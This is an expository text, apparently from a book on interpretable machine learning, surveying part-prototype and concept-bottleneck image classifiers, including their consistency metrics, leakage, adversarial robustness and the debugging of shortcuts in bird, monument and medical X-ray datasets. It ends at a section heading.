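A prototype is hard to interpret if it matches the head in one photograph and the feet in the next. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) used the 15 labelled part locations in the bird dataset to measure how often this happens. They drew a 72-by-72-pixel box around the point where a prototype matched best and noted which parts were inside.

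Let $a_{ij}$ be the share of a species' test pictures in which part $i$ is inside the box for prototype $j$. The prototype is consistent if at least one part reaches 80%, and the consistency score is the share of all $M$ prototypes that pass:

$$S_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{M}\,\#\{\,j:\max_i a_{ij}\ge 0.8\,\}$$

Suppose there are 30 test pictures of downy woodpeckers. A prototype whose box contains the bill in 27 of them (90%) is consistent. A prototype whose box contains the wing in 15, the belly in 12 and a leg in 6 is not, because even its most frequent part, the wing, is in the box in only 50% of the pictures.

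A prototype's stability score is the share of pictures in which its box contains exactly the same parts before and after random noise is added. The model's score is the average over all prototypes. The table shows results with the ResNet-34 backbone. TesNet is a later part-prototype network with a different similarity formula.

| Model | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% | 21.6% | 70.1% |
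| ProtoPNet | 15.1% | 53.8% | 79.2% |
| TesNet | 53.3% | 65.4% | 82.8% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 70.6% | 72.1% | 84.0% |

ProtoPNet's consistency ranged from 15% to 32% across five backbones, so most of its prototypes didn't consistently match the same part, even within a single species. Readers can easily miss this when a paper shows only a few well-chosen pictures.

Huang and colleagues centred the box by enlarging the similarity map, so some prototypes may have failed because the box was in the wrong place. Carmichael and colleagues found that the same PixPNet model had a consistency of 48% with the enlarged map and 67% with the corrected locations. But the test is lenient in one respect, because the box covers a tenth of the picture and may contain the bill, the forehead and an eye at once. A prototype that always lands on the head could be responding to any of them.

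Huang and colleagues trace part of the inconsistency to the way ProtoPNet learns. Chipping sparrows and field sparrows have almost identical wings, so a prototype for the chipping sparrow's wing should match both. But training penalises the prototype for matching the field sparrow, and this can make it stop representing the wing. They also found that ProtoPNet's final weight adjustment can give a species' own prototype a negative weight, so that a good match lowers that species' score.

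Their model therefore lets each prototype count only towards its own species. It also trains the final grid to preserve the layout of an earlier layer, where each cell still describes a small area. If two places in the photograph have similar features in the earlier layer, the corresponding cells in the final grid should be similar too. Simpler changes to the similarity formula, the training settings and the variety of prototypes raised consistency from ProtoPNet's 15.1% to 52.9%, and the two changes above raised it to 70.6%.

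The repaired model was 4.8 points more accurate than ProtoPNet and 1.7 points more accurate than an ordinary network with the same backbone. But nearly three in ten prototypes still failed the consistency test, and a cell in the final grid can still use information from the whole photograph.

### Removing a beak from an artificial bird

Removing a bird's beak from a real photograph means either leaving a hole or inventing what was behind it. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this problem by using computer-generated birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the software can render the same scene again with any of these parts missing. The training pictures include incomplete birds, so a bird without a beak isn't new to the network.

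Hesse and colleagues use the pictures to check an explanation in several ways:

- They remove each part in turn and compare the change in the class score with the importance that the explanation gave the part.
- They keep only the parts that the explanation treats as important, which should leave the label the same. They then remove those parts instead, which should change it.
- They work out which sets of parts are enough to identify the species. An accurate network must use at least one of these sets, so a complete explanation should include one.
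- They remove objects from the background to see whether the network was using them.

Suppose an explanation gives the beak 5 points, the tail 3 and the wings 1, but removing the beak lowers the class score by 1, removing the tail lowers it by 3 and removing the wings lowers it by 5. The explanation lists the right parts but ranks them in reverse order, so the correlation between the points and the score drops is −1. A person could not have noticed this by looking at the three patches, since all of them are plausible.

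To run these tests on ProtoPNet, someone has to convert its patches and similarities into one number for each part, and Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single correct way to do this. The first test also treats parts as if they acted separately. If a network gives points only when it finds the beak and the tail together, removing either one takes away all the points, and the two drops add up to twice the real total. Because the network has to be trained on the artificial birds first, the tests can show whether a design tends to give faithful explanations, but a nature reserve would still have to test the network it uses.

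*Tell me why* (2025) adapts the consistency and stability scores to these birds, for which the exact outline of every part is known. It also introduces completeness, the share of the total prediction that comes from the prototypes shown to the user.

### PCMNet: grouping patches into larger parts

Small patches of a fixed size can also fail because they don't match the size of the part. A patch may contain only a piece of a car's grille, and several prototypes may then show nearly the same piece. Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, in *Beyond Patches*, introduced PCMNet to deal with this. It works in three steps:

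1. It learns to assign the cells of the feature grid to a small number of parts, such as lights or wings, whose size and shape can vary from picture to picture. Nobody labels the parts for it.
2. For each class, it collects the feature vectors of each part from the training pictures and groups similar ones. The average of each group becomes a concept, such as a square headlight.
3. It compares the parts in a new picture with these concepts and adds up the weighted similarities.

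Alehdaghi and colleagues report that, with 30% of the object hidden, their model's accuracy is 7.2 points higher than that of ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, another part-prototype network. A model that uses larger and more varied parts should do better when one of them is covered. This figure doesn't show whether the grouping reduces accuracy when the whole object is visible.

PCMNet answers the complaint about patch size but leaves the localisation problem, because it builds its parts from the same kind of deep grid. It also adds a new gap. The class scores are

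$$o = W_1 z + W_2\, g + b$$

where $z$ contains the similarities to the concepts, $g$ contains features from everywhere outside the parts, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weights, and $b$ is a constant for each class. Alehdaghi and colleagues include $g$ to keep useful details that don't belong to any shared part. But $g$ also covers the background, so an auditor would need to see the total of $W_2\,g$ beside the concepts.

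Like ProtoPNet's prototypes, the concepts have no names. Alehdaghi and colleagues describe one decision about a car in terms of "lofty fenders" and a "shiny metal grille", but the grille's shininess may not have affected the score.

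## Monuments and birds classified from named parts

Someone has to inspect PCMNet's concepts after training to name them. Other researchers choose a list of named parts first and train a detector to find them, usually with pictures in which people have marked each part. A second stage then computes the class from the detector's results alone. Researchers call this human-readable intermediate layer a concept bottleneck. An auditor can check a statement such as "this façade has a horseshoe arch" against the photograph, instead of guessing what a prototype stands for.

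### Fourteen architectural elements

MonuMAI, a project at the University of Granada, collects photographs of historic buildings through a smartphone app. Its dataset contains 1,092 façades in four styles, on which art experts marked 4,583 architectural elements of 14 kinds. Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues used it in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* to test a classifier called EXPLANet. The experts consider each element typical of one or two styles:

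| Style | Typical elements |
|---|---|
| Hispanic-Muslim | horseshoe arch, lobed arch, flat arch |
| Gothic | pointed arch, ogee arch, trefoil arch |
| Renaissance | triangular pediment, segmental pediment, serliana, rounded arch, lintelled doorway, porthole |
| Baroque | broken pediment, Solomonic column, rounded arch, lintelled doorway, porthole |

A horseshoe arch narrows again towards its base, and a lobed arch has an edge of small curves. A serliana is an arched opening between two lower, flat-topped ones, and a Solomonic column is twisted like a corkscrew.

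The table is a simple knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link joins an element to a style. For calculations, a link has the value +1 if the element is typical of the style and −1 if it isn't. EXPLANet doesn't need the graph to classify a façade, which it does in four steps:

1. A detector draws boxes around possible elements and gives each box a probability for every kind of element.
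2. One version of EXPLANet, which uses a detector called Faster R-CNN, keeps only the highest probability in each box. Another, which uses RetinaNet, keeps them all.
3. EXPLANet adds up the probabilities for each element over all the boxes. The result is a list of 14 scores.
4. A small neural network with 11 intermediate units computes the style from the 14 scores.

A score can be ambiguous. A horseshoe arch score of 1.8 could come from two clear arches with a probability of 0.9 each or six doubtful ones with 0.3 each, so an auditor also needs to see the boxes.

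EXPLANet's last step, which computes the style from 14 scores for named parts, is also harder to interpret than ProtoPNet's weighted sum, because each of its 11 units mixes all 14 scores. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues therefore use SHAP, a post-hoc method, to estimate how much each part contributed. Because there are only 14 scores, an auditor can also set one to zero and rerun the last step.

### A façade with horseshoe and lobed arches

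If the second stage were a weighted sum, explaining it wouldn't require SHAP. Suppose a detector finds two horseshoe arches (probabilities 0.9 and 0.8), a lobed arch (0.7) and a rounded arch (0.3) on a façade. These probabilities and the weights below are invented.

| Element | Score | Weight for Hispanic-Muslim | Points | Weight for Renaissance | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horseshoe arch | 1.7 | 2 | 3.40 | −1 | −1.70 |
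| Lobed arch | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.05 | −1 | −0.70 |
| Rounded arch | 0.3 | −1 | −0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | | | **4.15** | | **−2.10** |

If Gothic and Baroque also score below 4.15, the label is Hispanic-Muslim. An auditor who sees no horseshoe arches in the photograph can delete that row. The totals become 0.75 for Hispanic-Muslim and −0.40 for Renaissance, so Hispanic-Muslim still scores higher. If the lobed arch is also a mistake, the totals become −0.30 and 0.30, and the doubtful rounded arch gives Renaissance the higher score.

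### Training the detector to agree with experts

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues also wanted EXPLANet to use the elements as an art historian would. Their training procedure, SHAP-Backprop, trains a second stage after each round of detector training and calculates its SHAP values. If $K$ is the link between an element and a style in the experts' graph and $S$ is the element's SHAP value for that style, the disagreement is

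$$\beta = \max(0,\, -K S)$$

$\beta$ is zero when the element pushes the prediction in the direction the experts expect. On one façade, the detector gave the rounded arch a score of 1.35 and the trefoil arch a score of 0.2. The experts consider the trefoil arch Gothic, but it contributed 0.04 towards Renaissance, so $K$ is −1 and $\beta$ is 0.04. If the building really was Renaissance, the simplest version of the procedure would multiply the detector's penalty for its mistakes on this façade by 1.04.

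Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues measured the effect by counting the links between elements and styles that SHAP found but the experts' graph lacked. The best of four versions reduced this disagreement from 0.93 to 0.55, and accuracy hardly changed. Two other versions increased the disagreement to more than 1. On a second dataset, PASCAL-Part, the version that had worked best reduced the disagreement only from 0.45 to 0.42, and accuracy fell by about two points.

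The results may be mixed partly because the procedure penalises the detector even for errors made elsewhere. The detector may have correctly identified the trefoil arch, which the second stage then wrongly counted towards Renaissance. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention penalising the second stage but did not try it.

### Greybox XAI and the cost in accuracy

*Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) uses a detector followed by a classifier that people can read directly. The detector assigns each pixel to an element or to the background. The system reduces this map to a list of ones and zeros that records which elements are present. A logistic regression then predicts the style from this list by rescaling a weighted sum into probabilities.

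The table compares both systems with ResNet-101, an ordinary network. PASCAL-Part contains 20 kinds of everyday object, such as cars, sheep and bottles. For EXPLANet, the table gives the result from the better of its two versions on each dataset.

| Publication | Model | MonuMAI | PASCAL-Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues | EXPLANet | 90.4% | 82.4% |
| | ResNet-101 | 84.9% | 87.2% |
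| Bennetot and colleagues | Greybox XAI | 94.0% | 88.3% |
| | ResNet-101 | 95.7% | 90.1% |

EXPLANet seems to beat the ordinary network on MonuMAI by 5.5 points, or about 12 of the roughly 218 test photographs. But the same kind of network did almost 11 points better in Bennetot and colleagues' experiments, so EXPLANet may have been compared with a weak baseline. The data may also have differed, since Bennetot and colleagues describe about 1,500 photographs and 15 elements. The fairest comparison is between models in the same publication with a strong baseline, where using named parts lowered accuracy by about two points on each dataset.

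The experts' graph alone is not enough to classify the façades. When Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues added up the scores of each style's typical elements, without training a second stage, accuracy was only 54.8%. Renaissance and Baroque share three elements, so a building with only those three gets the same total for both styles. A logistic regression that learned its weights from the elements people had marked was 97.7% accurate.

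An auditor can also see from those weights, but not from any single photograph, that the model will tend to call a building Baroque if it has only the three shared elements. The experts' graph gives no reason to prefer either style for such a building. Bennetot and colleagues report Baroque weights of 0.13 for the rounded arch, 0.07 for the lintelled doorway and 0.10 for the porthole, a total of 0.30. The Renaissance weights are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, a total of 0.06. The difference may be partly because MonuMAI has 354 Baroque façades and 247 Renaissance ones.

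The list of ones and zeros makes Greybox XAI easy to read but discards information. An element counts the same whether it covers one pixel or 3,000, and its position and how many times it appears don't matter. If the detector found a horseshoe arch lying on its side at the foot of a wall, the second stage would treat it like any other.

### PEEB: birds matched to written descriptions

An art historian can easily describe four styles, but describing the parts of thousands of bird species is a much larger job. In *PEEB*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave most of it to the language model GPT-4, which wrote a short description of each of 12 parts, such as the throat, wings and tail, for every species.

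PEEB uses a detector that can look for any part someone names in words. It finds the 12 parts in a photograph and turns each into a vector $x_i$. A text network turns the description of part $i$ for species $c$ into a vector $t_{c,i}$ of the same length. The score for the species is the sum of 12 dot products:

$$s_c = \sum_{i=1}^{12} x_i \cdot t_{c,i}$$

A dot product multiplies the corresponding numbers in two vectors and adds up the results, so it is large when the throat in the photograph fits the description of the throat. The screen can show the 12 boxes, the 12 descriptions and how much each pair added to the total.

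Because the descriptions are part of the calculation, people can change the classifier by rewriting them. In one example, PEEB misclassified an eastern bluebird, a species not on its list, as an indigo bunting. Pham and colleagues copied the bunting's 12 descriptions, changed the throat and wing descriptions to fit the bluebird, and added the new set as another species. PEEB then classified the bird correctly without retraining, though it gave the bluebird a probability of only 4.5%, the highest of the 201 species.

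Pham and colleagues compared PEEB with a classifier by Menon and Vondrick that uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Both classifiers use written descriptions of each species, but the CLIP-based one also uses the species' name. When Pham and colleagues swapped the descriptions between species, the CLIP-based classifier's accuracy on the 200 bird species in CUB-200-2011 fell only from 53.8% to 52.9%, because it relied on the names. The same swap reduced PEEB's accuracy from 64.3% to 0.9%, close to guessing.

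Without the names, the CLIP-based classifier was right only 5.9% of the time. PEEB never uses names, so its accuracy stayed at 64.3%. This comparison favours PEEB because the CLIP-based classifier wasn't designed to work without names. PEEB's lead over classifiers designed for that was between 1 and 10 percentage points.

PEEB had also met these species before. Pham and colleagues first trained it on nearly 300,000 photographs of almost 11,000 species, leaving out only the test pictures. In a stricter test, they removed all the CUB species from this training and then tested PEEB on species it had never seen:

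| Test on new species | PEEB | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 41.7% | 39.1% |
| Similar species in the training data | 44.7% | 48.6% |
| Only distant species in the training data | 20.3% | 15.5% |

PEEB can therefore recognise some birds from a description alone, but it is wrong more than half the time. With ordinary training on labelled CUB photographs, its accuracy rises to 88.8%, compared with 90.1% for the best black-box model that Pham and colleagues list. Much of this accuracy depends on the extra bird photographs. A lower-resolution version of PEEB reached 86.7% with them and 77.8% without them.

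Pham and colleagues checked the descriptions of 20 species and found that, on average, 45% were inaccurate. A wrong description can still help PEEB recognise a species it saw in training, because the model learned to match that text with that species' photographs. The text then works partly like a name for the species. Its meaning must matter too, since correcting some descriptions raised accuracy for those species by 10 points.

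An auditor should check that a description is true before accepting it as a reason. Editing a description can also go wrong, because CLIP's text network has trouble with "and", "or" and negation. Someone who changes "tail with dark spots" to "tail without dark spots" may not get the opposite result.

### Whether training on parts makes models more robust

Hoffmann and colleagues moved a ProtoPNet match from a bird's head to its belly by changing pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Training a network on parts marked by people might make it harder to mislead in this way. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, trained a network to outline an object's parts and a very small classifier to name the object from the outlines. On three datasets, this design was more accurate and more robust than ResNet-50, an ordinary network. When the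 two were equally robust, it was up to 15 percentage points more accurate on unaltered pictures. It also relied less on texture and was less affected by misleading cues.

*Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) takes its idea from Biederman's theory. Its model, ROCK, outlines the parts and then checks whether they touch where they should, such as a bird's head touching its body. ROCK therefore uses simple information about how the parts are arranged, which ProtoPNet and Greybox XAI ignore.

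The table shows results on pictures of ten kinds of object, before and after tiny changes designed to cause mistakes.

| Model | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network of similar design | 80.0% | 5.4% |
| Network that outlines whole objects | 82.2% | 14.4% |
| Network that outlines parts, without checking whether they touch | 84.8% | 19.4% |
| ROCK | 80.7% | 28.2% |

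ROCK did much better than the ordinary network on altered pictures, but it still misclassified more than 70% of them. Some of the improvement, 9 points, came from learning to outline whole objects rather than parts. Outlining the parts added another 5 points, and checking and weighting the connections added about 9 more.

The advantage was smaller in other conditions. On a larger set of 125 categories, with everyday damage such as blur, noise and fog, ROCK averaged 40.4%, compared with 38.8% for the best ordinary network. When Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model with their strongest method for resisting deliberate changes to images, ROCK led by about two to five points in the hardest tests.

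*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) notes that both groups tested their models only on small datasets suited to recognition by parts. It also warns that ROCK may look more robust than it is, because robustness tests usually follow gradients back through a model and one of ROCK's steps blocks them. Li and colleagues had tried to account for this with specially designed tests, including some that need no gradients, and ROCK still outperformed the models it was compared with.

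Detailed labels may also help whether or not they describe parts. *Feature Averaging* (2024) found in theory and in experiments that finer-grained labels can make classifiers more robust, which it describes as consistent with the results for part-based models. This explanation would fit the gain that ROCK's designers got from outlines of whole objects.

### Objections to a fixed list of parts

Marking parts takes a lot of human work. MonuMAI needed more than four expert marks per photograph, and someone also had to decide which elements belong to which style. The marks can be fairly rough, however. Greybox XAI's detector learned from boxes instead of exact outlines, and ROCK's from outlines reduced to a grid of 28 by 28 cells. Researchers can also reuse existing part outlines, such as those that an earlier conference paper, also called *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, provides for every category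 in ImageNet's standard set of 1,000. PEEB avoids most of the human work, but its inaccurate descriptions show that doing so can introduce errors. PCMNet needs no marked parts at all, but someone then has to work out what its concepts show.

A fixed list of parts can also leave out valid evidence. In PASCAL-Part, cars and buses have the same seven parts, and "leg" can mean a sheep's leg or a person's. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues think this is the main reason EXPLANet did worse than the ordinary network on this dataset, since a network that uses the whole image can distinguish a bus from a car by its shape. PEEB's 12 parts also leave out a bird's overall size.

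Developers can check whether a list of parts is good enough before they build a detector. Bennetot and colleagues recommend training the second stage on parts marked by people and comparing it with an ordinary network that takes the pictures as input. For MonuMAI, the marked elements gave 97.7%, so the 15 elements contain nearly everything needed to tell the four styles apart. A result of 70% would have meant that the list needed more elements. A short list also helps with an audit, because the second stage can't use the sky or a watermark unless the detector's scores carry information about them.

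Bennetot and colleagues acknowledge that their detector remains opaque, like ProtoPNet's backbone. The usual reply is that people can check the detected parts by looking. On one façade, Greybox XAI reported three elements that weren't there and got the style wrong, but anyone who knew the elements could have seen the mistake on its map.

This reply works for missing or imaginary parts, but not when the detector finds a real part for the wrong reason, as with the hypothetical "short bill" unit that responded to a dark bill against a pale background. PEEB's boxes can also mislead as ProtoPNet's rectangles can, because PEEB's transformer lets the vector for the throat include information from the rest of the picture.

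### Leakage: extra information in the part scores

A concept bottleneck should pass on only information about the named parts. But a graded score for a part, such as 0.7 or 0.9, can also carry other information, a problem researchers call leakage.

Suppose every building in a collection is either Renaissance or Baroque and has exactly one rounded arch, which is typical of both styles. The presence of the arch therefore can't be used to tell the styles apart. But the arch detector also responds slightly to carved decoration. It scores the arch 0.9 on Baroque façades, which have carving around the arch, and 0.7 on Renaissance façades, which in this example are plain.

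The second stage can then calculate

$$s_{\text{Baroque}} = 10\,(v - 0.8)$$

where $v$ is the score for the rounded arch. The result is 1 for every Baroque building and −1 for every Renaissance one, so the classifier is always right if it chooses Baroque whenever the result is positive. Its explanation attributes the label to the rounded arch. The arch is there, the detector found it and the arithmetic is correct, but the carving made the difference, and carving isn't on the list.

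Rounding the scores solves the problem in this example. If every score above 0.5 becomes 1, both kinds of building get a 1 and the second stage can no longer separate them. The classifier becomes less accurate, but the developers learn that their list needs an entry for carving. Rounding also removes legitimate information, such as the detector's uncertainty about an arch half hidden by a tree.

A detector that outputs only ones and zeros can also leak information about things other than the named parts. If developers train the detector and the second stage together and reward only the correct style, the detector may learn to report a porthole whenever it sees carving. Greybox XAI avoids this by training its detector only to find the elements people marked. Its second stage also learns from those marked elements, so it cannot learn to exploit peculiarities in the detector's output.

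EXPLANet is less protected against leakage because its second stage learns from the detector's graded scores. The RetinaNet version leaves more room for leakage because it passes on every probability for every box. That version was the more accurate of the two on MonuMAI but the less accurate on PASCAL-Part, so it is unclear from these results whether leakage helped. An auditor could check by retraining the second stage on the elements people marked instead of the detector's scores. In the example with the rounded arches, accuracy would then fall to chance.

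## Removing a shortcut by editing the parts a model uses

When an auditor discovers that a classifier gives points for a bird feeder, someone still has to make it stop. For an ordinary network this usually means changing the training pictures and training again, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with their doctors and nurses. In a part-prototype network, the feeder may have its own line in the sum, so developers can try to remove that line and leave the rest of the model alone. They repeat four steps:

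1. Inspect the training patches that best match each prototype.
2. Mark the prototypes that show something the model shouldn't use.
3. Change the model, either by disabling those prototypes or by retraining it to avoid them.
4. Test it on pictures where the shortcut is missing or points to the wrong class, and inspect the prototypes again.

### ProtoPDebug: a list of forbidden patches

Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) argue in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* that the obvious repair for ProtoPNet, deleting the faulty prototype, is fragile. If the network trains further, one of the remaining prototypes can learn the same shortcut. The model usually performs poorly if developers instead refit only the weights in the final sum, because a network with a strong shortcut can fit its training data without learning good prototypes for anything else.

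ProtoPDebug keeps a list of image patches that prototypes must not match. For each prototype, a person looks at the five or ten training pictures that match it best, with the matching region highlighted. If the region shows a bird feeder, the person marks it as confounded. The program then cuts out the box containing 95% of the prototype's activation and adds it to the forbidden list, either for one species or for all of them. If the region clearly shows a bill, the person can add it to a list of valid patches. The network then trains again with two extra penalties before the next round. The session ends when the person finds no more shortcuts in a round.

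For $C$ classes, the penalties for forgetting and remembering are

$$\ell_{\text{for}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\max_{p\in P_c,\,f\in F_c} g(p,f)\qquad \ell_{\text{rem}}=-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\min_{p\in P_c,\,v\in V_c} g(p,v)$$

where $P_c$ contains the prototypes of class $c$, $F_c$ its forbidden patches and $V_c$ its valid ones, and $g$ is ProtoPNet's similarity.

Suppose the downy woodpecker has two prototypes, whose similarities to a forbidden feeder are 4.6 and 0.3. The forgetting penalty counts only the higher similarity, so training moves the first prototype away from the feeder. Once its similarity drops below 0.3, the second prototype determines the penalty, so it can't start matching the feeder without raising the penalty again.

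The remembering penalty acts on the prototype that least resembles a valid part. If a class's two prototypes have similarities of 3.0 and 0.5 to a valid bill, training pulls the second towards the bill, although the first already matches it. This could make the prototypes too alike, but it can't have mattered much in the experiments. Bontempelli and colleagues switched the penalty off for the birds and gave it a weight of only 0.01 in the last round of the X-ray experiment, compared with 200 for the forgetting penalty.

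They also skipped the step that replaces each prototype with a training patch, because it pulled prototypes towards the shortcuts. Someone who inspects the repaired model therefore sees the patches closest to a prototype, whereas the original ProtoPNet shows a patch that matches it exactly.

### Coloured squares, branches and the sea

In the first experiment, Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training pictures of three of five bird species, with a different colour for each species. ProtoPDebug received one marked example of each square. On test pictures without squares, it did as well as a ProtoPNet trained on pictures without squares.

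The alternative was IAIA-BL, which needs people to outline the relevant pixels in individual pictures and penalises prototypes that match anything else. With three outlined pictures, IAIA-BL was no better than an unrepaired ProtoPNet. Even with every training picture outlined, it did worse than ProtoPDebug, although the researchers had tuned its penalty weight on the test pictures. Unlike an outline, which applies to only one picture, a mark on one square applies to every picture with a similar square.

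This result shows that the repaired network could recognise the birds without the squares. To test whether the network still responded to the squares, the researchers would have had to put them on the wrong species. They had also added the squares themselves, so nobody had to discover the shortcut.

The second experiment used natural backgrounds and real users. Bontempelli and colleagues chose five species for which backgrounds misled ProtoPNet badly. For each round, they recruited ten new participants, all native English speakers, through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. Participants said whether a highlighted patch covered part of the bird or only background, and a patch counted as a shortcut if 80% of them said background. Their agreement was 96%. They took six seconds per picture on average, so a round of ten prototypes with five pictures each took each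 person about five minutes.

In the first round, some prototypes showed branches or sky. Retraining removed most of these, but a prototype for another species then showed the sea, which nobody had marked. After two rounds of corrections, the participants accepted every prototype.

The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69. F1 combines the share of a species' pictures that the network correctly identifies with the share of the network's predictions of that species that are correct. Two species gained 0.26 each, while the other three gained between 0.01 and 0.06. The share of the prototypes' strongest activation that fell on the bird rose from 68% to 90%.

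The participants and this last measure both relied on ProtoPNet's enlarged similarity maps, which can highlight the wrong place. If a map highlights a branch when the match came from the bill, people will forbid the branch and leave the evidence the model actually used in place. The question the participants answered also can't reveal a shortcut on the bird itself.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

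Bontempelli and colleagues then tried to repair a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on these X-rays relied on annotations and on traces of how the images were taken. According to the first version of their paper, the training set had 250 positive and 7,390 negative X-rays. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative X-rays from different collections, which made it a fairer test of whether the repair would work on images from other sources.

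Over three rounds of corrections, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement, but the repaired network still performed poorly. If the score refers to the COVID-positive class, as is usual with two classes, labelling every test image positive would give an F1 of 0.51.

The feedback came from members of the researchers' own lab. Bontempelli and colleagues justified this by the high agreement among the people who had judged the bird images. But telling a bird from a branch is much easier than deciding whether a shadow in a lung is a sign of COVID-19. Lab members can probably spot printed letters and the edge of the picture, but judging the prototypes that show lung tissue would take a radiologist.

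### PIP-Net: a scoring sheet that can stay blank

PIP-Net, a later design by some of the researchers behind ProtoTree, makes it easier to disable a prototype directly. In the first stage of training, PIP-Net learns its prototypes without labels. The program makes two altered versions of each picture and penalises the network if it assigns the same patch to different prototypes in the two versions. The network could avoid this penalty by assigning every patch to the same prototype. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, a 2025 comparison of such models, describes a second penalty that prevents this by requiring every prototype to appear in each batch of pictures. PIP-Net uses labels only in the second stage, when it learns how much each prototype counts towards each class.

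For a new picture, each cell of the grid divides a total of 1 among all the prototypes. A prototype's presence score $p_j$ is its largest share in any cell, and the score for class $c$ is

$$s_c=\sum_j w_{c,j}\,p_j \qquad \text{with } w_{c,j}\ge 0$$

Because no weight is negative, finding a prototype can never lower a class's score. Training also sets most weights to exactly zero. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) points out that the prototypes with non-zero weights for a class fully determine its score, so an auditor can ignore the others. If the picture contains no prototype with a non-zero weight for any class, every score is zero and PIP-Net abstains.

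Suppose a photograph of a mole includes a colour chart, which PIP-Net has learned to associate with harmless moles. Each part adds its presence multiplied by its weight to a class's score. The chart adds 1 × 9 to "benign" and an evenly coloured area adds 0.5 × 4, while an irregular border adds 0.9 × 6 to "malignant". PIP-Net therefore labels the mole benign, by 11 points to 5.4. If someone sets the chart's weight to zero, the label changes to malignant, by 5.4 points to 2. If the chart had been the only evidence, both scores would be zero after this change.

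Abstention is useful, but it doesn't flag every unfamiliar picture. Before the edit, a photograph of a wall with a colour chart on it would also have scored 9 for "benign".

### Colour charts beside skin lesions

In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net* (2023), Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues tested this kind of edit on photographs of skin lesions from the public ISIC collection. About half of the benign lesions had colour charts (coloured ellipses) beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers knew about this shortcut in advance and had outlines of the charts. They found 43 prototypes that often overlapped a chart and set all their weights to zero, without retraining the model.

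The table shows the percentage of pictures that PIP-Net classified correctly before and after the edit.

| Test pictures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All unaltered pictures | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with charts | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Benign, without charts | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Malignant, unaltered | 67.0% | 69.3% |
| Malignant, with charts pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the shortcut, so it did not reveal the problem. Pasting the charts into images did, much as pasting a source tag onto a Ferrari exposed the horse classifier's shortcut. A pasted chart lowered accuracy on malignant lesions by 58 points before the edit and by 3.6 points after it. The remaining drop may have occurred because other prototypes still responded to the charts, or because the charts covered something useful.

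The explanations also became much shorter. For benign lesions with charts, the average number of relevant prototypes PIP-Net found per picture fell from 13.6 to 2.6 after the edit. The edited model still misclassified almost a third of the malignant lesions, so removing the shortcut didn't make it a good detector of skin cancer.

### An X-ray view for patients who can't stand

Nauta and colleagues also trained PIP-Net on hip X-rays from a Dutch hospital, and it was 94.0% accurate. Of the 42 prototypes that counted towards "fracture", 20 appeared only in one X-ray view. Staff take this view in the emergency room when a patient can't move, and such patients often have a broken hip. Nobody had planted this shortcut, and the researchers found it by inspecting the prototypes. Heat maps have been unreliable at revealing shortcuts that nobody suspected.

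Disabling the 20 prototypes had a very different effect from disabling the colour charts. For about half of the pictures with that view, all the scores fell to zero and the model abstained, so it had apparently been classifying them as fractures because of the view alone. For the other half, the remaining score might come from the broken bone or from other traces of the view, and the edit alone can't show which.

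When the model abstains, a doctor at least knows that it has nothing to add, but it abstains on the patients who are most likely to have a fracture. Bontempelli and colleagues' warning about deletion applies here, since the model had too little other evidence for many of these pictures. Nauta and colleagues suggest retraining the final weights after such an edit, but leave this to future work.

Whether the view is an improper cue also depends on the model's purpose. Immobility is real evidence of a fracture, but the doctor who ordered the X-ray already knows that the patient can't stand and wants to know what the bone looks like.

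The prototypes revealed other problems in the hospital's data and in MURA, a public collection of bone X-rays:

- In MURA, rotated text counted towards "normal".
- Most of the important prototypes for "abnormal" in MURA showed metal plates, screws or artificial joints. This is legitimate because MURA's definition of "abnormal" includes metal parts, but it would be a shortcut in a model meant to find new fractures.
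- A prototype for metal parts in the hand exposed a picture that someone had wrongly labelled "normal".
- In the ankle X-rays, one prototype for "fracture" showed casts and splints. These came from follow-up examinations that the hospital had meant to exclude.

A person can mark a prototype only if she can tell what it shows, and some were harder to judge, even with a trauma surgeon's help. The most important prototype for hip fractures always appeared at the joint, often slightly above the break. Nauta and colleagues thought it might respond to signs of arthritis and bone loss, which become more common with age and make fractures more likely, but they couldn't rule out a shortcut.

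PIP-Net also works better on some medical tasks than others. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which proposes a rival design, reports training PIP-Net to assign 14 labels to chest X-rays and getting meaningful predictions for only two. A different training setup might have done better. Even where the model works, doctors need a practical way to inspect and correct it. *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced Communication and Feedback Between Medical Experts*, a 2025 poster by Geerdink, Zhao and colleagues from the same hospital group, says that no interface yet connected models like PIP-Net to everyday clinical work.

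### YoursProtoP: prototypes split to suit one person

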